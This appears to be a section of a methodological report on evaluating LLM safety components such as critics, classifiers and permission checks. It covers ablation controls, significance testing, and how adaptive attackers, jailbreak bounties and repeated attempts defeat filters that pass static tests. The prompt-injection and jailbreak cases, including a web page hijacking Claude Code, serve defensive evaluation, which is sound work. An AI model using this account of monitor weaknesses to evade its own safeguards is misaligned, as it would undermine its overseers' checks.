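The shop's critic row compares two pipelines that differ in more than criticism. Without the critic, the main model writes one draft. With it, the critic comments on the draft and the main model may write a second one, for up to three model calls in total. The second draft gives the main model another chance to detect the attack, and the critic's prompt may contain policy rules that are missing from the main model's prompt. Any of these differences could cut the attack success rate from 9% to 6% even if the critic's comments were worthless.

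This matters most to a designer, who could spend the same money on extra drafts, better instructions or a larger main model.

### Controls for compute, revision and instructions

| Control arm | What it shares with the critic arm | What the critic's lead over it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several independent drafts and a majority vote | The computing cost | Whether criticism is a better use of compute than more attempts |
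| A request to revise, with no comments | The second chance | The value of getting comments |
| A placebo critic, whose comments are uninformative or belong to other drafts | The second chance, the extra calls and the length of the comments | The value of what the critic says about this draft |
| A first prompt that includes the critic's instructions | The instructions | The value of checking afterwards |

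Suppose the attack success rate is 9% with no critic, 8% after a bare request to revise, 7.5% with shuffled comments and 6% with the real critic. Of the 3-point reduction, 1 point comes from revising, 0.5 from receiving any comment and 1.5 from the content of the comments. If 7% of attacks have different outcomes under the two conditions being compared, detecting the 1.5-point effect takes about 2,400 attacks, four times as many as detecting the full effect.

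"Equal cost" depends on the unit. Let the prompt have c tokens and let every draft or comment have ℓ. The critic reads the prompt and the draft, and the main model then reads both again along with the comments. All three calls together use 3c + 6ℓ tokens, which is the cost of

3 + 3r drafts, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

Three drafts therefore match the number of calls, but if the prompt is as long as a draft, matching the number of tokens takes 4.5 drafts. Providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, so the number of drafts that costs the same is between 3 and 4.5.

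The systems being compared don't have to use exactly equal resources. *PACE: More Agents, More Samples, or More Thinking?* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026; unrelated to the defense called PACE) gives a separate condition for each conclusion. A comparison can show that the more elaborate system is better only if the baseline uses at least as much of the declared resources. It can rule out an advantage if a baseline uses no more than the elaborate system and does at least as well.

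Whether voting beats the shop's critic depends on how often the same attacks succeed in different drafts. Suppose the shop issues a refund only if at least two of three drafts would. If each attack succeeds 9% of the time, independently in each draft, voting cuts the success rate to 2.3%, well below the critic's 6%. If the same 18 attacks succeed every time, the rate stays at 9%, no better than with a single draft. Voting also needs answers that can match, such as "refund" or "no refund". To choose among three differently worded replies, the shop would need another model call to compare them, which is close to using a critic.

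### Leaked answers and weak baselines

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found three flaws in this evidence.

Some of the experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so revision could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of revision and was 41.8% after two. Random guessing with the key would have done nearly as well as revision with it, because two guesses among the four remaining options find the right one half the time, which would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

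Other experiments gave the baseline less compute than the method being tested. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a debate that generated nine responses scored 83.0%, compared with 82.5% for a majority vote among three independent responses and 88.2% for a vote among nine.

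The remaining flaw was a poor first prompt. On a task that requires a text to include a list of given words, one study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

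Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found the same problems. No major study had shown that a model could reliably improve its best first answer just by being prompted to criticize it, except on unusually suitable tasks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Revision worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when developers had trained it on large amounts of feedback data. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models revise well once they have good feedback but struggle to produce it.

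The models in these experiments are long out of date, and newer ones may evaluate their own output better. But the three flaws in the comparisons don't depend on the model, and all of them can make a new critic look more effective than it is.

### Debate against voting

Debate is the kind of critic stage most often tested at equal compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared or reversed when the single model could also sample several answers. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single answer and 71.5% for a debate among five agents. A vote on the answers those agents gave before the debate scored 74.7%, so the debate rounds used more compute and lowered accuracy.

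*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, using 23 small open models. Average accuracy on four tasks was 80.4% for one answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. Debate changed more wrong answers to right than right to wrong, so it would look effective from the transcripts alone, but voting improved accuracy about as much without any exchange between agents. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents reread one another's answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) criticizes earlier token-budget methods for leaving out the text that agents read from their peers.

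An equal-budget comparison can also be unfair to the more complicated arm. In Ferreira and colleagues' first results, debate scored 1.8 points lower than voting. Some transcripts were too long for the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in), and fixing this eliminated the gap.

The results are similar when the alternative is longer thinking. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens, and single agents matched or beat debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested a single agent told to work carefully, try several approaches and verify. On a set of hard knowledge questions, a Qwen model working this way scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, against 60.7% with 17,401 tokens for debate. On hard math problems, however, the same model scored 43.5%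 with the longer answer and 58.8% with debate, so the paper is too generous when it describes the longer answer as comparable to or better than debate for all three of its models. Revision in isolation, where agents don't see each other's answers, scored 61.0% on the math problems with less than a third of debate's tokens.

Communication can help more when agents hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same information, their messages can't add any, although the extra computation may still help. A second experiment therefore split the evidence between agents. Debate beat a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but it did worse than a placebo with mismatched message content and worse than picking one of the four options at random. Without those last two comparisons, the experiment would have misleadingly suggested that debate worked.

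### Critics trained for the job

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports Kamoi and colleagues' exception for training. It used reinforcement learning to train critics first to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to give useful advice. On the MATH benchmark, such a critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 45.7% to 58.4%. Xi and colleagues also report that K rounds of answering, criticism and revision used compute more efficiently than a vote among 3K answers. This is the right kind of comparison, but it matches the number of model calls rather than tokens, and it leaves out the compute used to train the critic. The type of training also mattered, since a critic trained only by imitation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AQuA, a multiple-choice math test, from 63.4% to 59.5%.

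Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to advise larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the agent's recent work and comments on its strategy. An untrained critic serves as a control, because it adds the same interruptions and a similar amount of compute. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agents solved these shares (in percent):

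| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

The better of the trained 4B and 8B critics produced gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points, all with p < 0.001 on the exact McNemar test. Gandhi and colleagues report the better of two critique frequencies for each arm, which inflates the numbers a little but can't explain p-values this small.

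The control shows that the source of the gain differs between agents. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with an untrained critic and much better with a trained one, so the quality of the advice mattered. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the untrained critic accounted for 8.2 points of the 14.2-point gain. That agent often ran out of steps before submitting anything, and the critics are told late in each run to recommend submission. With the untrained critic, the share of runs that ended in a submission rose from 36.0% to 70.4%. An automatic reminder to submit might have achieved part of that increase without any critic.

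At least one of the gains also holds after accounting for cost. With a trained 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B solved 25.2% of tasks at $0.03 each, compared with 20.0% at $0.08 without a critic, because the agent needed fewer steps. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this is an advantage over the plain agent, but it may not be an advantage over the best other way to spend $0.08.

If the critic is stronger than the main model, the study also needs a control in which the stronger model works alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and could suggest exact code, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks, so Opus was partly doing the job itself.

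The results are less clear for critics without special training. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) asked an agent 50 open-ended questions about biological datasets and added a critic either after the agent's initial plan or at the end of its analysis. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. "Better" and "worse" are the numbers of questions whose scores rose or fell by more than half a point in one run, and the p-values come from a sign test on those counts.

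| Model and critic position | Better | Worse | p-value | Average score over three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, end | 16 | 9 | 0.23 | 2.08 → 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after plan | 11 | 17 | 0.34 | 2.08 → 1.92 |
| Qwen3-235B, end | 7 | 12 | 0.36 | 1.85 → 1.73 |
| Qwen3-235B, after plan | 9 | 13 | 0.52 | 1.85 → 1.56 |

Only one of the four combinations raised the average score. The paper's headline improvement of up to 22% corresponds to a single run in which the score rose from 2.04 to 2.49. Over three runs the rise is 15%, and the experiment had no equal-compute control. Panigrahi and colleagues also conclude that a final critic mostly helps poor answers. But they grouped the questions by their first score, so some of this pattern is regression to the mean, because rerunning the agent without a critic would also tend to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest.

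Developers can save compute by calling the critic only when it is likely to help. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, call it only when the agent gives no action a clearly higher probability than the others. Their system raised success on simulated household tasks from 24.6% to 78.3%, but it also repeatedly fine-tuned the agent on its own successes, so that increase does not measure the value of criticism. For a safety critic, the agent's uncertainty may also be a poor trigger, since an agent that has been manipulated can still be quite confident.

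### A gain of two problems out of 30

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the controls from the table, revision without criticism. Its method generates eight solutions to a math problem, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and takes a majority vote. With this method, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on the 500 problems of MATH500, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions.

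The full method makes 104 model calls per problem and the plain vote makes eight, so the comparison is far from equal in compute. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of solutions fixed and did not give the vote an equal compute budget.

The ablation removes the criticism but keeps the rewriting and correction. Accuracy on MATH500 was still 55.6%, so the critic accounts for only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain. Even without the critic, the model's score nearly doubled. This may be partly because rewriting repaired answers that the scoring script couldn't read, but the reported results aren't enough to tell.

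Even the 2.4-point gain is uncertain. It is a net 12 problems out of 500, and the paper reports no repeated runs, error bars or count of changed answers. If 21 problems were right only with the critic and 9 only without it, the exact test gives p = 0.04. If more than about 30 problems switched between right and wrong, the gain is not significant. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the critic raised accuracy from 0.0% to 6.67%, a difference of two problems (p = 0.5). The same model also scored 6.67% with one plain answer and no revision. On the AMC competition problems, the critic added 5 points, but using four rounds instead of five also added 5 points.

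The ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks) are more convincing together than individually. The pipeline scored higher with the critic in nine and tied in one, which would give a p-value of 0.004 if the comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent, because both models were tested on the same problems, but a small benefit is plausible. Bilal and colleagues also conclude that criticism does more than add tokens. Their ablation can't show that, because removing the criticism also removes its tokens and at least a quarter of the model calls. A placebo critic would have tested the claim directly.

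### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

A critic's net effect is the number of wrong answers it makes right minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. A net gain of 12 could mean 12 answers fixed and none broken, or 62 fixed and 50 broken. Developers can count both by saving each draft and comparing it with the final version.

Suppose the critic repairs a share f of wrong answers and spoils a share s of right ones. If the drafts have accuracy p, revision changes it by

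(1 − p)f − ps

which is negative whenever p is above f / (f + s). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this threshold for rounds of debate, and the same arithmetic applies to a critic. With f = 30% and s = 5%, the threshold is 86%. A model that starts at 80% rises to 82%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92%.

This is one reason a critic that helps a weak model may hurt a strong one. Gandhi and colleagues' agents solved only 3% to 22% of their tasks alone, so a critic had many failures to fix and few correct solutions it could break. In Huang and colleagues' test on GSM8K, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-4's score from 95.5% to 89.0%.

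For a safety critic, the two counts are harmful drafts stopped and harmless drafts spoiled. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's second guardrail design, the review step stopped 15% of the answers to harmful prompts that would otherwise have gone out and spoiled 2.4% of the answers to harmless ones. By the same formula, the review spoils more harmless answers than it stops harmful ones unless at least 14% of the answers respond to harmful prompts, and the share in most real traffic is probably far lower.

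A harmful answer is usually worse than a needless refusal, so weighting them equally is too strict. If a harmful answer is weighted 20 times as heavily, the break-even share drops to about 0.8%. The review blocked too few answers to make either threshold precise, but if a developer reports both counts, customers can apply their own traffic and weights.

### From reasoning tasks to safety critics

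Evidence from math and coding applies only partly to safety. Voting is hard to beat in math because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer gets the most votes. An attacker's message can affect every draft, and if it causes the same failure in all of them, voting doesn't help. A critic that has a different prompt, or that isn't shown the attacker's message, might then do better than results on math problems suggest.

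A safety critic may also have information that the main model lacked. If the shop's critic can look up whether an order exists, its feedback resembles the tool-based feedback that worked in Kamoi and colleagues' survey. The fair control gives the main model the same lookup before it writes.

Kamoi and colleagues found this kind of control missing from research on harmful text. Several studies had a model revise its own harmful responses, including the work on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes its output against written principles. The first prompt often did not ask for a harmless answer, so the measured benefit of revision includes whatever asking for one would have achieved. The survey also lists removing toxic language among the tasks on which models failed to correct themselves without an outside tool.

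The shop could test the critic directly on its 200 attacks and 200 harmless requests. It would add the policy to the main model's prompt, save the drafts, and have each one revised under three conditions: with the real critic's comments, with a bare request to revise, and with critic comments taken from another conversation. A vote among four or five fresh drafts would serve as the equal-compute comparison. If the real critic stops no more attacks than the shuffled comments do, any benefit comes from writing a second draft, which the shop can do without a critic.

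## What audits of published research show

Several researchers have counted how often published papers include a significance test or some measure of uncertainty, the minimum recommended in the earlier sections. Their audits cover language technology and machine learning in general rather than safety components.

### How many papers report a test

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, 2021) read 769 papers that compared translation systems, all from the ACL conferences, the main ones in language technology. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. In the largest audit, de Wynter (*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, 2024) used GPT-4o to label more than 2,000 papers, mostly highly cited ones. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*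 (2018) includes a keyword search of papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The blog post *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* gives an informal count from an information retrieval conference.

| Papers | Number | Share with a test or a measure of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2017 | 194 | 11% at most |
| ACL 2017, experimental long papers | 180 | 35% |
| TACL (a journal) 2017, experimental papers | 33 | 55% |
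| Machine translation, 2010–2020 | 769 | 65% in the best year, 2011 |
| New benchmarks, 2018–2024 | 445 | 16% |
| Language-model papers claiming the best results to date, 2020–2024 | 57% of over 2,000 | about 25% |
| SIGIR 2025, papers with several comparisons | 63 | 40% |

Each audit used a different standard and a different kind of paper, so the rows don't form a trend. Bean and colleagues set a lenient standard, counting any uncertainty estimate or test used to compare results, and still only 16% of papers met it. The papers they audited present a new benchmark rather than a new method, so the comparison between models may not be the main claim. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers separately, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52 across all the questions, so the percentages are approximate.

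Two of the audits applied the same standard to papers from different years, and both found that statistical testing became less common. It fell sharply from 2016 in machine translation, and between 2023 and 2024 in de Wynter's sample. De Wynter also found that papers claiming the best results to date included tests less often than other papers.

GPT-4o's labels matched de Wynter's on about 92% of the papers checked, averaged over all criteria. If GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity for statistical tests were both 92%, correcting for its errors would lower the measured 25% to a true rate of about 20%.

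Papers correct for multiple comparisons much less often than they run statistical tests. At ACL 2017, 110 papers used several datasets, and three of them corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the sampled SIGIR 2025 papers, 25 ran tests and two of those (8%) applied a correction. The blog post also describes a SIGIR talk that showed a table of about 250 numbers on one screen, with ten measures for each of 25 systems. The table allows 3,000 pairwise comparisons.

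Even a correctly calculated interval applies to the cases of interest only if the test items are a random sample of them. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of the benchmarks drew their items purely at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% used only data that were easy to get. For most benchmarks, the interval therefore describes other items collected in the same way, which may differ from the cases a developer cares about.

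A statistical test also can't correct an unfair comparison. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the machine-translation papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and changed only how the text was split and punctuated before scoring. BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, rose 2.3 points, from 25.5 to 27.8. The top two systems in that year's competition were only 1.1 points apart. An ablation is usually safer because one team scores every arm with the same software, but a baseline row copied from another paper has the same problem.

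### Ablation tables

None of these audits examined ablation tables separately, and there may be no large audit that does. The closest is a small audit in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) of methods that learn from data tables, many of them by using the meaning of column names. It screened 12 studies and found nine that altered or removed this semantic information in an ablation, for a total of 25 comparisons. Two of the other three used such information but reported no ablation of it. The audit then classified each comparison by whether it had an adequate control, didn't have one, or was described in too little detail to tell. Most of the studies came from the paper's own review of related work, so they can't represent ablations in general.

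Abramovich and Chechik, whose benchmark tests how well models plan ablations, found that 48% of submissions to ICLR from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. The published papers they collected averaged four ablations each. Of these ablations, 41% removed a component and 59% modified one, with an average of 3.3 alternatives per modification. If every alternative is a separate arm, that is about nine comparisons per paper, before counting different benchmarks.

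The rates in the table above are probably too high for ablations. Marie and colleagues counted a paper as having a test if it tested at least one comparison, and that comparison is more likely to be the main result than a row of the ablation table. Krishnamachari describes running ablations on a single seed under a single set of conditions as a common failure, but doesn't count how often it happens. He recommends giving ablations the same seeds, intervals and effect sizes as the main result.

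### What happens when researchers repeat the work

Raff reported in 2019 that he had tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, with little or no use of the original code, and had succeeded for 63% of them. A failure doesn't prove that the original result was false, since the paper may have left out an important detail.

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, surveyed 149 researchers in language technology and machine learning in 2022 and another 149 in 2024. Of the 2024 respondents, 120 had tried to recreate someone else's work in the previous five years, and 82 had tried to recreate their own.

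| How often the results were broadly the same | Others' work | Own work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 3 | 23 |
| Frequently | 47 | 53 |
| Sometimes | 56 | 6 |
| Rarely | 14 | 0 |

The gap between the columns suggests that missing information causes many of the failures. Of the 120 respondents who tried to recreate others' work, 102 had trouble getting the code, data or other materials, and 103 had trouble getting them to run. But respondents may also have judged their own results more leniently, and researchers who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to answer the survey.

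Human evaluations, in which people rate a system's output, are especially hard to repeat. The ReproHum project studied this problem, and the title of its 2023 report lists the obstacles as *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the fourth in a series of exercises in which teams rerun earlier evaluations. Of the 36 people in the 2024 survey who had tried to recreate a human evaluation, 26 had difficulty getting full details of its design and 22 found some of its conditions impossible to recreate. This affects ablations too, because developers rely on human labels to correct an automated judge. They should publish those labels and the instructions given to the labelers.

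Some well-known claims about language models have not survived closer study. De Wynter notes that some claims about emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, "evaporate" under better statistical methods. By contrast, the self-correction gain that Huang and colleagues traced to a poor first prompt was large enough to pass a significance test on all but the smallest test sets, so counting missing significance tests would not have revealed the problem.

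### Whether checklists help

Many conferences ask authors to fill in a checklist of what their paper reports. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzed 10,405 of these checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and when papers were grouped by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance between groups (r² = 0.53). Single answers made little difference, with acceptance 0.9 points above average for a "yes" and 0.7 points below for a "no".

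This doesn't show that a checklist improves a paper, because careful authors have more to report and probably also write better papers. The 664 submissions with "yes" for every checklist item had below-average acceptance rates at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of their authors ticked every box just to get through the form.

One item is whether the paper reports summary statistics of its results, such as the mean, variance or error bars. At the two conferences that used this wording, 51.0% and 45.0% of authors answered "yes". At the other two, the item was about variation across the settings tried during tuning, and 23.7% and 32.0% answered "yes". Papers with a "yes" on this item had a slightly lower acceptance rate than average, which was true of only two other items, so reviewers do not seem to have rewarded error bars.

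Authors reported all these figures themselves. At NeurIPS 2019, another large conference, authors said code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%. If authors overstate their use of error bars in the same proportion, the true figure is about 36%, not 51%. The best evidence that checklists work has the same problem, because it compares authors' checklist answers with a hand audit of a sample of 50 papers from 2018. Eight of ten items were more common in the checklist answers. *ConfReady* (2025) presents a tool that helps authors complete the checklist, and notes that their answers don't always match the paper.

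Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. The conference EMNLP began doing so in 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao then collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers (*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, 2026).

Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. In the main track, 44.9% of 2,074 explanations were empty or at most ten words long. Length is a crude measure, since "we ran each model once because of the cost" is short but informative. Contradictory answers are more worrying. In 15.5% of main-track papers, authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to one that depended on it. In fifty papers, for example, they reported running no computational experiments and then answered "yes" to a question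 about those experiments. Jinnath and Zhao have no comparable data from before publication became the rule, so the answers may still have improved.

The current item on statistics covers both whether a paper reports descriptive statistics such as error bars and whether it is clear that a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. Authors who ran everything once, without error bars, and said so could reasonably answer "yes". The section on experiments had one of the highest rates of "yes" answers, but a "yes" to this item does not show that a paper has error bars.

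Firm requirements may work better than questions. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of papers with a limitations section held steady while the share with statistical tests fell. De Wynter attributes the steady share to the ACL conferences' rule that every paper must discuss its limitations. But a paragraph on limitations takes an hour to write, and error bars can require several more runs of every arm, so a rule requiring them would probably meet more resistance.

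Attitudes may be changing faster than practice. In the 2024 survey by Thomson and colleagues, 97% of researchers said that work in their field should be easy to recreate, and 9% were happy with how the field handles this. No single answer about views or experience had changed significantly since 2022. When two annotators grouped the answers into three broader themes, attempts to reproduce work and awareness of the issue had increased significantly, but steps to make one's own work reproducible had not. This pooled analysis is weak evidence of improvement because it followed two dozen separate questions that showed no clear change.

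Researchers' stated habits can also differ from what they publish. Of the 108 respondents who had performed a human evaluation in the past five years, 60% said they usually run one when they report automatic scores. In a separate review of ACL papers from 2022 to 2024, only 21 of the 115 papers with an evaluation included a human evaluation.

### From "no test reported" to "finding false"

The title of the SIGIR post claims more than its evidence supports. The post counts missing tests and corrections, but nobody reran the experiments to see which findings were false. It also estimates, from a small sample at a related conference, that 45% of tests would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other 55% are not necessarily false, because the correction also removes many real effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly notes that the 16% Bean and colleagues found does not mean the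 remaining benchmark differences are all noise.

A difference is equally noisy whether or not anyone calculates its standard error. A reader can calculate p-values from the counts in the shop's ablation table even if the developers never ran a significance test.

The share of untested findings that are false depends mostly on how many of the components work. Let π be the share of components that work, a the chance that a working component gets a favorable result, and b the chance that a useless one does. The share of favorable results that are true is then

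πa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

Suppose every working component raises the score by 3 points, and the paired standard error is 1.9 points. If any higher score counts as a favorable result, a working component has a 94% chance of getting one, and a component with no effect has a 50% chance. If the result must also be statistically significant, those chances fall to 35% and 2.5%.

| Share of components that work | Claims based on a higher score that are true | Claims based on a significant result that are true |
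| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 65% | 93% |
| 10% | 17% | 61% |

Most claims in a field that never ran significance tests could still be correct if its developers usually had good ideas. If good ideas were rare, two in five claims could be wrong even in a field that always tested for significance. Requiring significance would also mean missing 65% of the working components at this sample size. The figures assume that each team makes one comparison and reports it whatever the outcome. Selective reporting would lower the figures in both columns.

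Even a large difference between two scores needs a significance test. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with the same token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell by 6.8 points, which most readers would take as a large loss of quality, but the difference was not statistically significant because that one sentence caused the whole drop.

If a paper doesn't report a significance test, it hasn't shown that its result is larger than the noise, and readers have to check for themselves. They can run a paired test only if the paper gives the result for each item. If it gives only a percentage for each arm, without the number of items, they can't even calculate an unpaired confidence interval.

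## Whether a test result carries over to attackers and real use

The shop's interval of 3.5% to 10.2% for the full pipeline applies only to further attacks collected the same way as the first 200. Beyer and colleagues warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger, partly because the prompts a system receives in use may come from a different distribution. Batalis compares the problem to a drug that slows the growth of two lung cancer cell lines but may still fail against other lung cancers and in patients.

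A safety check's miss rate can differ greatly between test sets, as it did for the check in Claude Code. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases (Wilson interval about 9% to 30%). *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The check missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

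Part of the difference arose because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which the system allows without running its classifier. Even among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and see no contradiction. Both intervals can be correct, so a developer has to decide which set of tasks is closer to their own.

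### Attackers who study the filter

Nobody was trying to defeat the check in either of those tests. Let m(x) be the chance that attack x succeeds. A test estimates the average of m(x) over attacks like those in the test set, while an attacker who studies the check looks for an x that maximizes m(x). If one attack in 200 always succeeds and the others never do, the average is 0.5% but the worst case is 100%. Testing more attacks from the same source narrows the confidence interval around 0.5%, but it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

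In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They conclude that passing a test shows only that the test failed to break the defense, so the result is convincing only if the testers tried hard to break it.

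Adaptation also complicates ablations, because stored attacks were often developed against one particular arm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid outsiders to attack a model guarded by input and output classifiers, then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against versions with classifiers removed. Attack success was about 14% with no classifiers, 2% with the input classifier alone and 0.5% with both.

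The attackers wrote those prompts to get past both classifiers, often by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. An attacker facing only the input classifier would write different prompts and might well succeed more than 2% of the time. The output classifier may therefore add more than the 1.5 points it appears to. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about an improved system, because they scored it on the same prompts and no attacker had targeted it.

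A fairer comparison lets people develop new attacks against each arm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this for four generations of the filters. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
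| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production version as the most robust of the four. The counts support this but are too small to establish it. Even if every attempt were independent, the difference between the top and bottom rows would have a p-value of about 0.3. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the attempts are not independent, and the organizers changed the bounties and questions between rounds.

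The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that got the system in the third row to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the program did find jailbreaks that worked across the target questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no special insight can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

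1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5% and 200 attempts, that is 63%. The formula also changes the apparent value of a component. For the shop's critic, which lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%, it gives:

| Attempts | Success with critic | Success without critic | Critic's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| 10 | 46% | 61% | 15 points |
| 50 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 200 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |

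The critic helps most against an attacker who gives up after about ten attempts, and barely helps against one who never gives up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is about 17 with the critic and 11 without it.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who resends one fixed message will succeed less often than the formula predicts, because some messages fail every time, while one who learns from each refusal will succeed more often.

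Limits on retries can be valuable for the same reason, though an ablation that allows only one attempt would show no effect from them. If the shop suspended accounts after five blocked messages, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 2.5% chance per account. Claude Code has a similar limit, which according to Anthropic stops the agent and brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

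### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported the results of a test of Claude Code's safety check by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm it had commissioned. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on. Weeks later, an outside researcher's targeted attempts succeeded up to 80% of the time on a small sample, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said the system was working as designed.

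The two results are compatible. Counted by scenario, the clean result puts an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate of similar attacks, but the researcher's attempts were of a different kind. A small sample can also reveal a weakness much more easily than it can rule one out. Even four successes in five attempts would give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 28% to 99%. "Up to 80%" is presumably the best of several conditions, so it would overstate the average success rate, but an attacker can use the best condition every time.

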